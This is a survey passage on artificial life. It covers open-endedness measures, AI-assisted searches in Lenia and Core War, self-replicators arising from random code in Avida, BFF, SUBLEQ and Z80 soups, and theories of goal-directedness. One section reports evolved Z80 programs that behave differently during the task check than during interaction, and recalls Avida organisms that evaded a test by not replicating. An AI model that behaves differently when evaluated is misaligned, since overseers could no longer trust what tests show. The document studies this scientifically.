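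Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, applied several measures of open-endedness to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites and the programs they exploit evolve against each other. They concluded that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than on measuring it, because any measure depends on a model of what the system can do, and an open-ended system will eventually do something the model does not cover. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues instead that measuring open-endedness is both possible and important. It defines a system as open-ended for an observer if what the system produces remains both novel and learnable to that observer. Random noise does not qualify because an observer can't get better at predicting it. Under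 this definition, a system may be open-ended for one observer and not for another.

*A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) sets out steps for detecting the continuing generation of interesting new entities and interactions, one kind of open-endedness on a revised list. Channon considers it a grand challenge to make complexity grow at a higher order in a system where it can already increase indefinitely with scale.

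### Lenia and searches that use AI models

Much recent work looks for novelty by selecting for it. Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2018, is a cellular automaton in which cells have continuous values instead of a few fixed states. It produces smooth patterns that hold together and move about like microscopic animals. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, evolved such patterns by ranking them against an archive of earlier ones on three criteria:

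- **Homeostasis:** how stable the pattern remains over time.
- **Distinctiveness:** how far it is from the average pattern.
- **Sparsity:** how few archived patterns resemble it.

A pattern's rank falls for every archived pattern that is at least as good on all three criteria and better on one. Lorantos and Spector call these objectives intrinsic because the scores depend on the current population, not on progress towards a fixed end state. In another sense the objectives are not intrinsic, because Lorantos and Spector chose all three and a neural network outside the patterns supplies the descriptions that determine how similar two patterns are.

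Lorantos and Spector compared this ranking with selection for homeostasis alone, in 50 trials of 2,500 generations each. The average mass of the patterns rose by 0.73 per cent and their variety by 0.91 per cent, while complexity, measured by how well the patterns compressed, fell by 1.06 per cent. These differences were statistically significant, but even tiny differences can be significant with up to 51,200 final patterns per method. They interpret the fall in complexity as a sign of more modular structure, but it could equally mean that the patterns were slightly simpler. They had not yet applied the activity statistics or MODES, so the study does not show whether novelty would have continued.

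Other researchers have used foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad collections of data, to judge these worlds. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used a model that had learned to match images with captions. Their method searches through the rules of artificial worlds, including Lenia, for a world whose images match a written description, a set of worlds that differ from one another, or a world that keeps producing new images. In the last case, it compares each image from a run with the most similar earlier one and favours worlds where the two still differ greatly. The search found previously unseen patterns in Lenia, as well as cellular automata that kept producing new images by this measure.

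When a person writes the description, they set the criterion. The other two searches use the model's measure of visual difference, which it learned from pictures and captions made by people. The model is faster than a human observer and probably closer to human taste than a file-compression program is. But its measure is still fixed, as Stepney and Hickinbotham would object. A new internal mechanism that left a creature's appearance unchanged would not raise the score. The score also can't establish that novelty would continue after the run ends.

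Language models can also supply the variation. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) returned to Core War and used a language model, instead of random mutation, to write and revise the programs. Each round searched for a new program that could defeat all the winners of earlier rounds, so the task kept getting harder even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

Over many rounds, changing opponents kept making the programs better at fighting human-written programs they had never faced. But the programs' behaviour also became more alike across separate runs, as if they were converging on one good general strategy. The criterion throughout was winning at Core War. It came from the game and the researchers, not from the programs, and the language model that wrote the programs was following instructions to pursue it.

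## Self-replicators from random code, 2017 to 2026

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written ancestor that could copy itself, so copying was built in even when it wasn't rewarded. Researchers at Michigan State University and Google have since run experiments without such an ancestor to see how often a self-replicator appears in random code and what happens to the soup of programs once one exists.

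### How rare self-replicators are in Avida

Researchers wrote Avida's ancestors by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce one. In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) calculated the odds of randomly generating a standard 15-instruction ancestor. Avida's language has 26 possible instructions, so a thousand processors, each testing a million random programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find that particular program.

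But other programs can also copy themselves. Adami and LaBar found 58 self-replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions. They counted a program only if its offspring could also reproduce, because many programs divided once into two programs that could not reproduce.

*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) then tested every possible program of eight instructions, nearly 209 billion. Of these, 914 could replicate, about one in 228 million. Exhaustive searches of programs with five, six and seven instructions found none, so eight is the minimum.

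Replicators are more common among the longer programs, at about one in 17 million for 15 instructions. Adami and LaBar explain this by measuring how much information a replicator needs:

information = −log₂₆(replicators ÷ all programs of that length)

The result is 5.9 for programs of eight instructions and 5.1 for programs of 15. A random program of either length therefore needs the equivalent of five or six correct instructions, and a longer program has more places for them.

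All 914 replicators contain the three Avida instructions that claim memory, copy one instruction and split off the offspring. Avida provides these operations, so a random program can replicate if it happens to arrange them in a working loop. The replicators fall into two types with different loops, and no single mutation turns one type into the other.

A replicator that arises by chance might still be unable to evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) raised the possibility that Avida's organisms evolve well only because they descend from a hand-written ancestor. To test this, C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each of the 914 replicators, with the usual rewards for nine logic functions. Nearly all the replicators evolved higher fitness. The more common type grew longer and acquired some of the rewarded functions, while the other type acquired few or none.

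C G and colleagues also put ten copies of every replicator into one world and repeated the contest 200 times. In 131 contests, the winning lineage descended from one of the three programs that were fittest at the start, which differ only in the order of their first three instructions. They concluded that the first replicator's identity matters a great deal if replicators are rare, because later evolution must build on whichever one appears, but that the fittest usually take over if many appear together.

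Adami and LaBar also sped up the search by counting how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators and generating another billion programs with the same frequencies. This produced 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many. Similarly, random typing is more likely to produce English words if E comes up more often than Z.

### Tapes that rewrite one another

Avida has a built-in instruction for producing offspring. The Google researchers behind *Computational Life* used a soup in which nothing is ever born or removed. It contains 131,072 (2^17) programs, called tapes, each made of 64 random bytes. The tapes interact in three steps:

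1. The system picks two tapes at random and joins them end to end.
2. It runs the joined tape as a single program, which can change any of its own 128 bytes. The run stops after 8,192 characters at most.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

The system repeats this with pairs from across the soup in rounds called epochs. There is no fitness function, and a tape can spread only by overwriting others. The random encounters come from Fontana's function soup, but here the two programs change each other instead of producing a third.

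The language, BFF, extends a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing when the computer reaches them. Instructions act on two movable positions, or heads, which both start at the first byte. One replicator that evolved in the soup uses six of the ten instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `{` | Moves the write head one place left |
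| `.` | Copies the byte at the read head to the write head |
| `>` | Moves the read head one place right |
| `-` | Subtracts 1 from the byte at the read head |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the code between them until the byte at the read head is 0 |

The tape begins with `[ [ { . > ] - ]` and ends with the same characters in reverse order. When it comes first in a pair, the inner loop works like this:

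1. `{` moves the write head left from the first byte, which takes it round to the last byte of the joined tape.
2. `.` copies the first byte there.
3. `>` moves the read head to the second byte.
4. `]` finds that this byte is not 0 and sends the computer back to the start of the loop.

The next round copies the second byte to the second-to-last position, and so on. After 64 rounds, the partner's tape holds the replicator's bytes in reverse order. Because the replicator reads the same in both directions, the reversed copy also works. The code at the end of the tape never runs during copying, but it becomes the beginning of the offspring.

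A byte of 0 would end the inner loop early, but the outer loop then resumes the copying: `-` changes the 0 to 255, and the second `]` jumps back to the start. In one run that the researchers traced, the first replicator, which appeared around epoch 2,355, lacked this protection. Zeros then spread through the soup until a new family of replicators took over. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, likens this to a disease followed by immunity. The zeros were a by-product of copying, though, and the immunity is a loop that keeps running when it reads a zero.

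### How often replicators took over

In a soup of random code, recognising a replicator is difficult because it may copy only part of itself or put the copy in the wrong place. The researchers therefore looked for takeovers, using a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy of the individual bytes − compressed size per byte

Both terms are in bits. The first depends only on how common each byte value is, and the second also reflects any repeated patterns. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and do not compress, so they score 8 − 8 = 0. A soup containing only one byte value also scores 0, because both terms are close to 0. If every tape is a copy of one tape that contains 16 byte values equally often, the entropy is 4 bits but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is nearly 4. A sharp rise in the score indicates that one kind of tape has filled the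 soup.

The researchers ran each of four set-ups 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random, with background mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

Only three of the 1,000 short runs had a takeover, so most of the successful long runs probably did not contain a replicator from the start. The planted replicator shows that a takeover can happen within 128 epochs, but that most lone replicators fail. Half the time, a replicator is second in its first pair, so the other tape's code runs first and may destroy it.

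The runs without mutation are the best evidence that interaction can create replicators. Once the soup had started, only the tapes' own code changed them, and takeovers were at least as common as with mutation. The researchers concluded that self-modification, rather than lucky starting tapes or mutation, was the main source of replicators in these soups.

When the researchers put tapes on a grid and let them interact only with nearby tapes, replicators spread outwards in a wave. They spread more slowly than in the well-mixed soup, where a replicator can roughly double its numbers each epoch, but different variants could coexist and compete.

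### A language in which none appeared

Replicators also emerged in versions of the programming language Forth and in the instruction sets of two early microprocessors, the Z80 and the 8080. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself to the other tape, and replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs.

SUBLEQ was the exception. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less, which is enough to compute anything a computer can. The shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes, so they designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough. Planted replicators often took over in both versions, but random soups stayed almost completely random after billions of executions.

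The most likely explanation is the replicator's length. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random sequence would have about a one in 10^60 chance of matching. The BFF replicator's inner loop has only five characters. SUBLEQ soups also did not produce some sequences more often than others, so they did not build up partial replicators on the way. The researchers think length is important but probably not the only factor, and two related languages are too few to show how much it matters.

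Self-replication is possible in SUBLEQ, but it did not arise in any of the random soups. Like SUBLEQ, the cellular automaton that Cotler and colleagues designed can perform any computation, but it cannot support self-replication of the kind they define.

Fischbacher argues that these soups are also very different from real chemistry. To run `]`, the computer must search back for the matching bracket while counting any others it passes, which would be nearly impossible for a simple molecular machine. The model has no source of energy to drive the computation.

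He also disputes the common assumption that the fastest replicator must drive out its competitors. Two mirror-image molecules might form from the same ingredients, each helping to make more of its own kind. If both can also break back down, the more abundant kind breaks down in greater numbers, and the mixture ends up with equal amounts of each, even if one had a head start. A BFF soup does not have to obey this thermodynamic constraint, so although takeovers do happen in the soup, chemical replicators need not behave the same way.

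### The 2026 revision

The 2024 experiments detected a replicator only after it had spread, so they could not distinguish its first appearance from its spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original study, separated these steps in *BFF*.

A direct test for replication runs a program with a partner made of random bytes, takes whatever is now in the partner's place, and runs that with a new random partner. The test repeats this for five rounds in several separate chains, then compares the results. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive. The number of rounds is odd so that the test also detects replicators that reverse themselves each time.

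Using a slightly different version of BFF, they counted how many programs they had to test before the first replicator appeared. Each interaction in the soup counts as two programs, because it can change both tapes:

| Source of programs | Average number tested |
|---|---:|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
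| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times as efficient as sampling every byte value equally. But generating programs in which half the bytes were instructions was about 11 times as efficient as the soup, even though these programs never interacted. In the 2024 version of BFF, a uniformly random tape contains only two or three instructions on average, compared with 32 when half the bytes are instructions. The value 64 makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one tape apart, so that each byte goes to the matching place on the other tape.

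This comparison may be unfair to the soup. Sampling produces a completely new program each time, while an interaction usually changes only 1 or 2 per cent of the bytes. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested a random walk, in which each byte had a small chance of mutating between tests:

| Chance of mutation per byte | All values equally likely | Frequencies from the soup | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
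|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 35 million | 7.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 1 million |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |

At the two higher rates, which match the soup's rate of change, mutation with equal byte frequencies was 40 to 88 times slower than the soup. Mutation was also slower when it used the soup's byte frequencies. It was faster only when the researchers chose frequencies that favoured instructions.

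The claim that interaction is an unusually good way to find replicators is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2024. Interaction searches better than blind mutation, but random changes guided only by knowledge of which bytes are instructions do better still. This is a simpler form of the method Adami and LaBar had used in Avida, which first required some replicators to get the instruction frequencies from.

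Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators in the soup form step by step from smaller pieces. They defined a merger as a copying operation that brings together bytes not previously copied together, and cancelled interactions that built up too many layers of mergers or combined material from too many sources. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits. When the researchers blocked all copying, code that raised or lowered individual bytes by 1 still produced replicators in about 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs.

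These limits stopped replicators from taking over. Interaction is still necessary for replicators to spread, because one produced by random sampling has no other program to overwrite and remains a single program. The 2024 takeover rates therefore remain valid, as does the finding that interaction alone can produce a replicator.

### Adding tasks to a Z80 soup

Cicala and colleagues asked whether programs in such a soup could evolve to solve problems as well as copy themselves. Their soup contains 524,288 random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code. It is divided into 32 niches, each a 128 by 128 grid of programs with its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to calculate n² by repeated addition.

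Before a program can interact, the system tests it on three whole numbers between 0 and 15. Its chance of interacting is then:

- **If all three answers are correct:** 1 − C × k/512
- **Otherwise:** 0.3

Here k is the average number of steps the program ran during the test, up to a limit of 512, and C sets the penalty for taking longer. With the usual C of 0.3, a program that solves the task in 25 steps has a chance of 0.985, and one that uses all 512 a chance of 0.7.

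A program that solves the task therefore gets up to about three times as many chances to run with a partner. But a replicator will eventually overwrite any program that has no copying code, even one that calculates n³ perfectly.

### From Load–Push to LDIR

The first replicators to take over used pairs of Z80 instructions. A Load instruction puts two bytes into the processor, and a Push instruction writes them to the partner's end of the joined memory. Each further pair writes two more bytes, just in front of the previous two. Without a loop, the replicator needs a chain of pairs that fills all 32 bytes, which leaves no room for code that solves a task.

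Later replicators used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The shortest version in the study's robustness tests has four bytes. Two set the destination to the start of the partner, and the other two are the LDIR instruction. The processor's default settings make LDIR copy from the start of the program. This four-byte replicator leaves 28 bytes free for other code.

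Tasks sped up the change to LDIR, because a program could use the free space to gain more interactions. But the change also happened without tasks. LDIR replicators tolerate mutations better, partly because mutations in the 28 free bytes usually leave the copying code intact.

After the researchers disabled LDIR and two similar instructions, the programs evolved a longer loop around LDD, which copies one byte at a time. When programs were rewarded for arithmetic tasks, this loop consistently replaced Load–Push. Without the reward, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The reward therefore influenced how the programs reproduced, although no rule rewarded one method of copying over another.

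### Linked and isolated niches

Programs normally interact with a neighbour in the same niche, but 5 per cent of partners come from anywhere in the soup. These long-range interactions let solutions to easy polynomials reach niches with harder ones. When Cicala and colleagues removed them, no niche solved anything harder than a linear polynomial such as 2n. When they raised the share to 50 per cent, the programs solved fewer of the harder tasks than at 5 per cent.

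Population size does not explain the difference. In a separate test, the researchers gave each task its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in one niche. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the easiest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

In Avida, Lenski and colleagues had similarly found that EQU evolved only when they also rewarded simpler functions. The Z80 researchers chose a set of tasks with 18 linear, ten quadratic and four cubic polynomials, but the route from one solution to the next emerged during the runs.

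A control experiment tested whether programs benefited from having to evolve their own copying. In this version, the system simply replaced the second program with an exact copy of the first:

| Tasks | Runs solving each task with evolved copying | Runs solving each task with built-in copying |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | More than 96% on average |
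| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Built-in copying was clearly better for solving the harder polynomial tasks, since programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and always passed on exact copies. When programs had to evolve copying, solutions to the same task descended from a wider range of niches. Raising the mutation rate in the control did not produce the same variety.

### Programs that behaved differently in the task check

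The penalty for running longer led many programs to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, some programs stopped early during the test but kept running when they had a partner.

They could do this because register D, a part of the processor, holds the input number (0 to 15) during the test but always holds 0 during an interaction. A program that stops only when D is not 0 will therefore stop in nearly all tests but never at that point in an interaction. This behaviour became more common as the penalty increased, but the correlation was weak (0.21 across 800 runs).

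One program that evolved to calculate n² skips copying during the test. It contains the two bytes of the LDIR instruction, but when D is not 0, the processor reads them as part of an address in a longer instruction. When D is 0, the program jumps to the second byte of that instruction, so the processor reads the same two bytes as LDIR and copies the program.

Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 steps. With C at 0.3, that raises the chance of interacting by at most 2.7 percentage points, but a small advantage can spread over many epochs. The copy would have been useless because the system discards the partner's half of the memory after each test.

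These programs have only a limited similarity to Ofria's organisms, which avoided deletion by not replicating in his test, because these programs do solve their intended task. The n² program also doesn't detect that it is being tested. If the test input happens to be 0, it copies itself just as it would in an interaction.

### What "no goal was given" means in each experiment

In their 2017 search of Avida programs, C G and colleagues listed every program and checked which ones could replicate. The programs did not compete, so the ability to replicate gave none of them an advantage. In follow-up experiments, the replicators competed with each other in an environment that rewarded nine logic functions.

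The 2024 soup comes closest to having no goal. It had no stated objective, and the researchers' measure of takeover did not affect which tapes survived. However, the researchers did provide a copying instruction, loops and a partner to write on, which made replication possible. Once a replicator appeared, its ability to overwrite other tapes gave it implicit fitness.

The programs in the random searches of 2026 did not have even implicit fitness. The researchers used the replication test to decide when to stop counting, but a program that nearly passed was no more likely to survive than one that did nothing.

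The Z80 experiment had a stated objective for each niche but none for reproduction, although the penalty for extra steps affected when programs copied themselves. The branch on register D is the most elaborate behaviour in any of these soups, but it only links a number to an action, and the program never compares the results of copying with those of not copying.

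## When does a digital organism have a goal of its own?

Anyone who has read the Z80 program that branches on register D can predict its behaviour without supposing that it wants anything. Animals have no code to read, so philosophers and biologists have had to decide what else would count as having a goal. Some define a goal as a description that helps an observer predict a system. Others define it as an effect that natural selection has favoured, as the system's own continued existence, or as something inside the system that represents outcomes and guides its choices. These definitions usually give the same result for people but different results for digital organisms, which can copy themselves without repairing themselves, or learn from a score that no longer tracks survival.

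### A description that predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, without working out its physics or its design. He called this the intentional stance. In his view, if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, the system really does have beliefs and desires, whatever its internal parts look like.

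Dennett's intentional stance seems to make goals too easy to come by, since a stone that rolls downhill could count as wanting to reach the bottom. His defenders reply that treating something as having a goal must let us predict more, or predict with less work, than a plain description of its mechanism would. The stone fails this test, and so does the Tierra parasite, because anyone can read its 45 instructions. Someone who thought the parasite wanted a host would expect it to try something else when its call failed, but it never does.

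In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the harder problem of measuring goal-directedness. They examine a proposal by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a decision's goal-directedness by how well one can predict it by assuming that the system does whatever best achieves the goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly, and one that wanders at random gets the lowest score. But if a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it walks, so random wandering achieves the "goal" as well as any plan. If a second mouse competes for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

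It is also hard to specify an agent's goal, because the same behaviour can fit several. A mouse walking through a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the observer's model of it. They recommend simulating agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour arises, without first deciding which goals the agents contain.

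Their argument is strong against any claim to have found a system's one true goal, but weaker against comparisons between two descriptions of its goal. "Wants cheese" and "wants whatever smells of cheese" predict different behaviour when an experimenter puts down a scented block of wood, and the observer can't choose which prediction comes true. Someone can always propose a finer pair of descriptions, but many of these comparisons have an answer.

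### An effect that selection favoured

In 1958, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" so that biologists could call a behaviour end-directed without implying that a purpose had caused it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan later argued that the function of a trait is, roughly, the effect that made earlier copies of it spread. Hearts exist because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function and making a thumping noise is not. This gives a standard of failure that implicit fitness alone lacks, because a heart that cannot pump is defective even if its owner leaves many children. By the same reasoning, the function of the parasite's call is to find a host's copy routine, because parasites spread by using one.

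A theory based on history has the odd consequence that the first self-replicator to arise by chance in a soup of random code has no functions, because selection has not yet acted on any copy of it, though the same 64 bytes do have functions many generations later. Millikan accepted a similar consequence for an exact double of a person formed by accident. This may be tolerable in a theory of biological function, but it means that no test of the program itself could show whether it had a goal.

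Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that selection comes too late to explain agency. They argue that a learning program's standard of success is not its own, because an engineer usually supplies its reward. Some biologists derive an animal's rewards from set points, such as a normal body temperature, but then attribute the set points to evolution. Evolution has no purposes of its own to pass on, they argue, and it requires things that already maintain themselves and reproduce with variation, without explaining how those began.

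Hamidi and Deacon think the series can end only with a physical system that works to hold itself together. Their candidate is the autogen, a hypothetical structure that combines two chemical processes, each of which would bring itself to a halt if it ran alone. In one, catalysts produce one another. In the other, molecules assemble into a container. The catalysts' reactions also produce the container's molecules, so a container tends to form where the reactions are fastest. It then encloses the catalysts and stops their reactions from continuing unchecked, and when it breaks, they rebuild it. A flame does not qualify, because it consumes the fuel it depends on as fast as possible. The autogen can succeed or fail at persisting, and nobody outside it set that standard. On this account, heredity develops later, out of self-maintenance.

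Hamidi and Deacon do not claim to have shown how such a process would start evolution in a brain, and they regard it as necessary for human agency but far from sufficient. A defender of selected effects can also accept most of the argument. Evolution may not explain its own beginnings, but the goals it later produces could still belong to the organisms that carry them, just as a heart has a function regardless of what explains the first cell.

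The random-code experiments show that evolution can begin in a computer without anything like an autogen. A tape in the 2024 soup does no work to survive, and stays the same until mutation or another tape changes it. Hamidi and Deacon could answer that the computer and its power supply do the work of preserving the tape. If so, these soups illustrate their point about borrowed conditions, but can't test their account of how self-maintenance arose.

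### Continuing to exist

Maturana and Varela originally treated purpose as something an observer ascribes to a self-maintaining system, but Varela later changed his mind. In 2002, he and Andreas Weber argued that a self-producing system has a purpose of its own, because events can be good or bad for its continued existence.

Ezequiel Di Paolo found self-production too coarse a basis for goals, because it only separates survival from destruction, and a hungry animal and a well-fed one are both alive. For a system to treat one condition as worse than another, he argued, it must detect when it is heading towards the limits of its viability and act to change course. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* likewise connects goal-directedness with the ability to monitor and adjust the conditions for survival. Randall Beer defined viability precisely for the glider, a small moving pattern in the cellular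 automaton Game of Life, by working out which disturbances it survives. The glider has definite limits of viability but cannot detect when it is near them.

### Chemical organisation theory

Chemical organisation theory applies the same idea to reaction networks in general. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio (2018), in *Chemical organization theory*, a paper that dates from 2005, built on Fontana and Buss's work. They define an organisation as a set of molecules that meets two conditions, which Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz (2024), in *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*, summarise as adding nothing new and losing nothing that is there:

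- **Closure:** reactions among the members produce only members.
- **Self-maintenance:** all the reactions that the members make possible can run at once, at some set of rates, without a net loss of any member.

The second condition is that the set maintains itself, meaning its reactions can all run at rates that produce each molecule at least as fast as they use it up. This is written S**v** ≥ 0, where the stoichiometric matrix S gives the net change in each molecule every time each reaction happens, and **v** lists the reaction rates, all of which must be above zero.

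Leaving one molecule out of Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio's example gives a network of three molecules. Molecule a is a permanent catalyst, while b and c can decay:

| Reaction | Rate | Change in b | Change in c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a + b → a + 2b | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| b + c → 2c | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| c → b | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| b decays | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| c decays | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **0** |

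No reaction makes or uses up a, and at these rates b and c also hold steady. The set {a, b, c} is therefore an organisation.

The set {b, c} is closed, and each molecule can be made from the other. But without a, the first reaction cannot happen. The two conversions only turn b into c and c into b, while decay removes both, so no choice of rates can prevent a loss. Veloz and Bassi (2026), in *Synergy and Complementarity*, call such a set a semi-organisation because it makes everything it uses, but not necessarily enough of it.

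The full network also responds differently to different losses. If an experimenter removes every b, the reaction c → b soon restores it. If every c is removed, nothing makes more of it, and the soup stays at {a, b}, which is also an organisation. Removing a eliminates both other molecules. We can predict all this from the reactions alone using the theory, but only as a matter of what could last. Veloz and Bassi point out that the molecules present in any steady state form an organisation, but an organisation may not have a steady state at the speeds its reactions actually run. In this example, too little a would let b decay faster than the first reaction could replace it, and both b and c would disappear.

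Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, use chemical organisation theory to define a disturbance, an action and a goal. They then add the cybernetic ideas of reference levels, which a system acts to maintain, and negative feedback, which corrects departures from them. Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, distinguishes reaching an existing goal from what he calls the "becoming of a goal", in which a self-maintaining organisation forms without a prior target and its continuation becomes the goal. Heylighen and Busseniers, in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, similarly model autopoiesis as a closed and self-maintaining network.

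Flames also maintain themselves for a while, so self-maintenance alone doesn't distinguish organisms from them. In *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022) distinguish the two by their degree of resilience. Living things survive a wider range of disturbances by using negative feedback, storing resources, and making the same resource in more than one way (degeneracy). On this view, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, but some critics want a sharper line.

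### Separating autonomy, goal-directedness and agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw the line at what a system makes for itself. They are interested in constraints, relatively lasting parts that steer faster processes, as an enzyme steers a reaction. A constraint wears out and something must renew it. Their theory, which appeared in June 2026, separates three conditions that other writers often run together:

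- **Autonomy:** the system renews the constraints on which its existence depends, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- **Goal-directedness:** it responds to disturbances in ways that favour its continued existence.
- **Agency:** it uses an internal structure, which it also produces and maintains, to adjust its dealings with its surroundings before the relevant future arrives.

A fourth condition, open-endedness, requires the system to change the variables and standards by which it operates. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not present these conditions as a sequence that every system must follow. A virus, for instance, evolves but is not autonomous, because its host renews the constraints it needs.

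The test for autonomy is much stricter than the test for an organisation in chemical organisation theory. In the three-molecule network, molecule a steers the production of b, but nothing in the network makes a, so the set is an organisation without being autonomous. A thermostat fails the autonomy test for a similar reason, since its maker chose what it senses, what it controls and which temperature counts as correct.

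López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose ways to test such claims. To test autonomy, an experimenter interrupts a constraint and sees whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around the interruption. The claim of autonomy is weaker if the experimenter or a host supplies the constraint. To test agency, the experimenter checks whether knowing an internal variable improves predictions of the system's future viability, and whether disrupting that variable impairs viability-preserving behaviour more than general damage would. Both results are needed because a variable that only predicts viability may be a side effect, and one that only affects behaviour may be part of ordinary feedback.

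López-Díaz and Gershenson call these measures preliminary, and their forecasts for particular systems are hypotheses. For example, they expect laboratory vesicles that grow and reproduce without any biological parts to score low on anticipation. They would consider the measures too permissive if the vesicles scored as strong agents.

No digital organism builds the processor that runs it, so none is autonomous if the processor is a constraint that the experimenter supplies. But a cell doesn't make the laws of chemistry either. If the processor counts as the physics of the digital world, an AlChemy organisation meets the standard for autonomy surprisingly well, because its members replace the functions that random deletion removes. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a system of any material could qualify, and they ask investigators to state where the system's boundary lies before testing it.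 Some of the disagreement about digital organisms is therefore about where to draw that boundary, which experiments can't settle.

### An objective inside the system

The remaining answer looks for an internal objective, and so keeps apart what a creature pursues and what helped its ancestors.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find a system's goals by looking inside it. Different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, so there may be no common sign to look for. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse searching for cheese might represent only something yellow. They cite work on real mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

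In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a second program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither a simple linear program nor a more flexible one did better than chance.

This shows that a goal can be hard to read from a network's weights, but it is weak evidence that the network has no goal. The research that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise used the activity of networks, which may be easier to interpret than raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's own networks also only sorted points into classes, which is a minimal sort of goal. More importantly, one can change part of a system and observe the effect without a general method for reading goals. For example, changing the sign of a plant weight in an Ackley–Littman creature reverses what it learns about plants, no matter how another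 creature might store the same preference.

These creatures' evaluation networks respond to an input that plants normally produce, so a decoy that produced the same input would attract the creatures too. At most, they have an objective about that input, and whether to call it "wanting plants" depends on how often plants and the input occur together.

### Five digital cases

The four answers give different verdicts on the same organisms:

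| Case | Useful description | Selected effect | Self-maintenance | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlChemy organisation | Disputed | No: it has no offspring | Disputed | No |
| Tierra parasite | No: reading its code predicts more | Yes: using a host's copy routine | No: it does not renew its own code | No |
| Avida organism under Ofria's test | Disputed | Yes: not copying when it receives the test's inputs | No: it does not renew its own code | No evidence of one |
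| Ackley–Littman creature | Yes: it looks for food | Yes, except for evaluations that inborn behaviour shields | Disputed | Disputed |
| Random-code replicator | No: reading its code predicts more | Not for the first one, but yes for later copies | Disputed | No |

The parasite and the Avida organism show most clearly how selected effects differ from represented objectives. Both have a history of selection, but neither is known to rank outcomes.

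The dispute over how to describe the AlChemy organisation is about whether "it is trying to preserve itself" predicts anything that the list of reactions does not. To test this, an experimenter could write down what each description predicts, then remove all copies of one function at a time. For the three-molecule network, the goal description would predict recovery from losing either b or c, but the network would recover only from losing b. The mixed recoveries in the 2024 re-run of AlChemy suggest that the goal description would be wrong fairly often there too.

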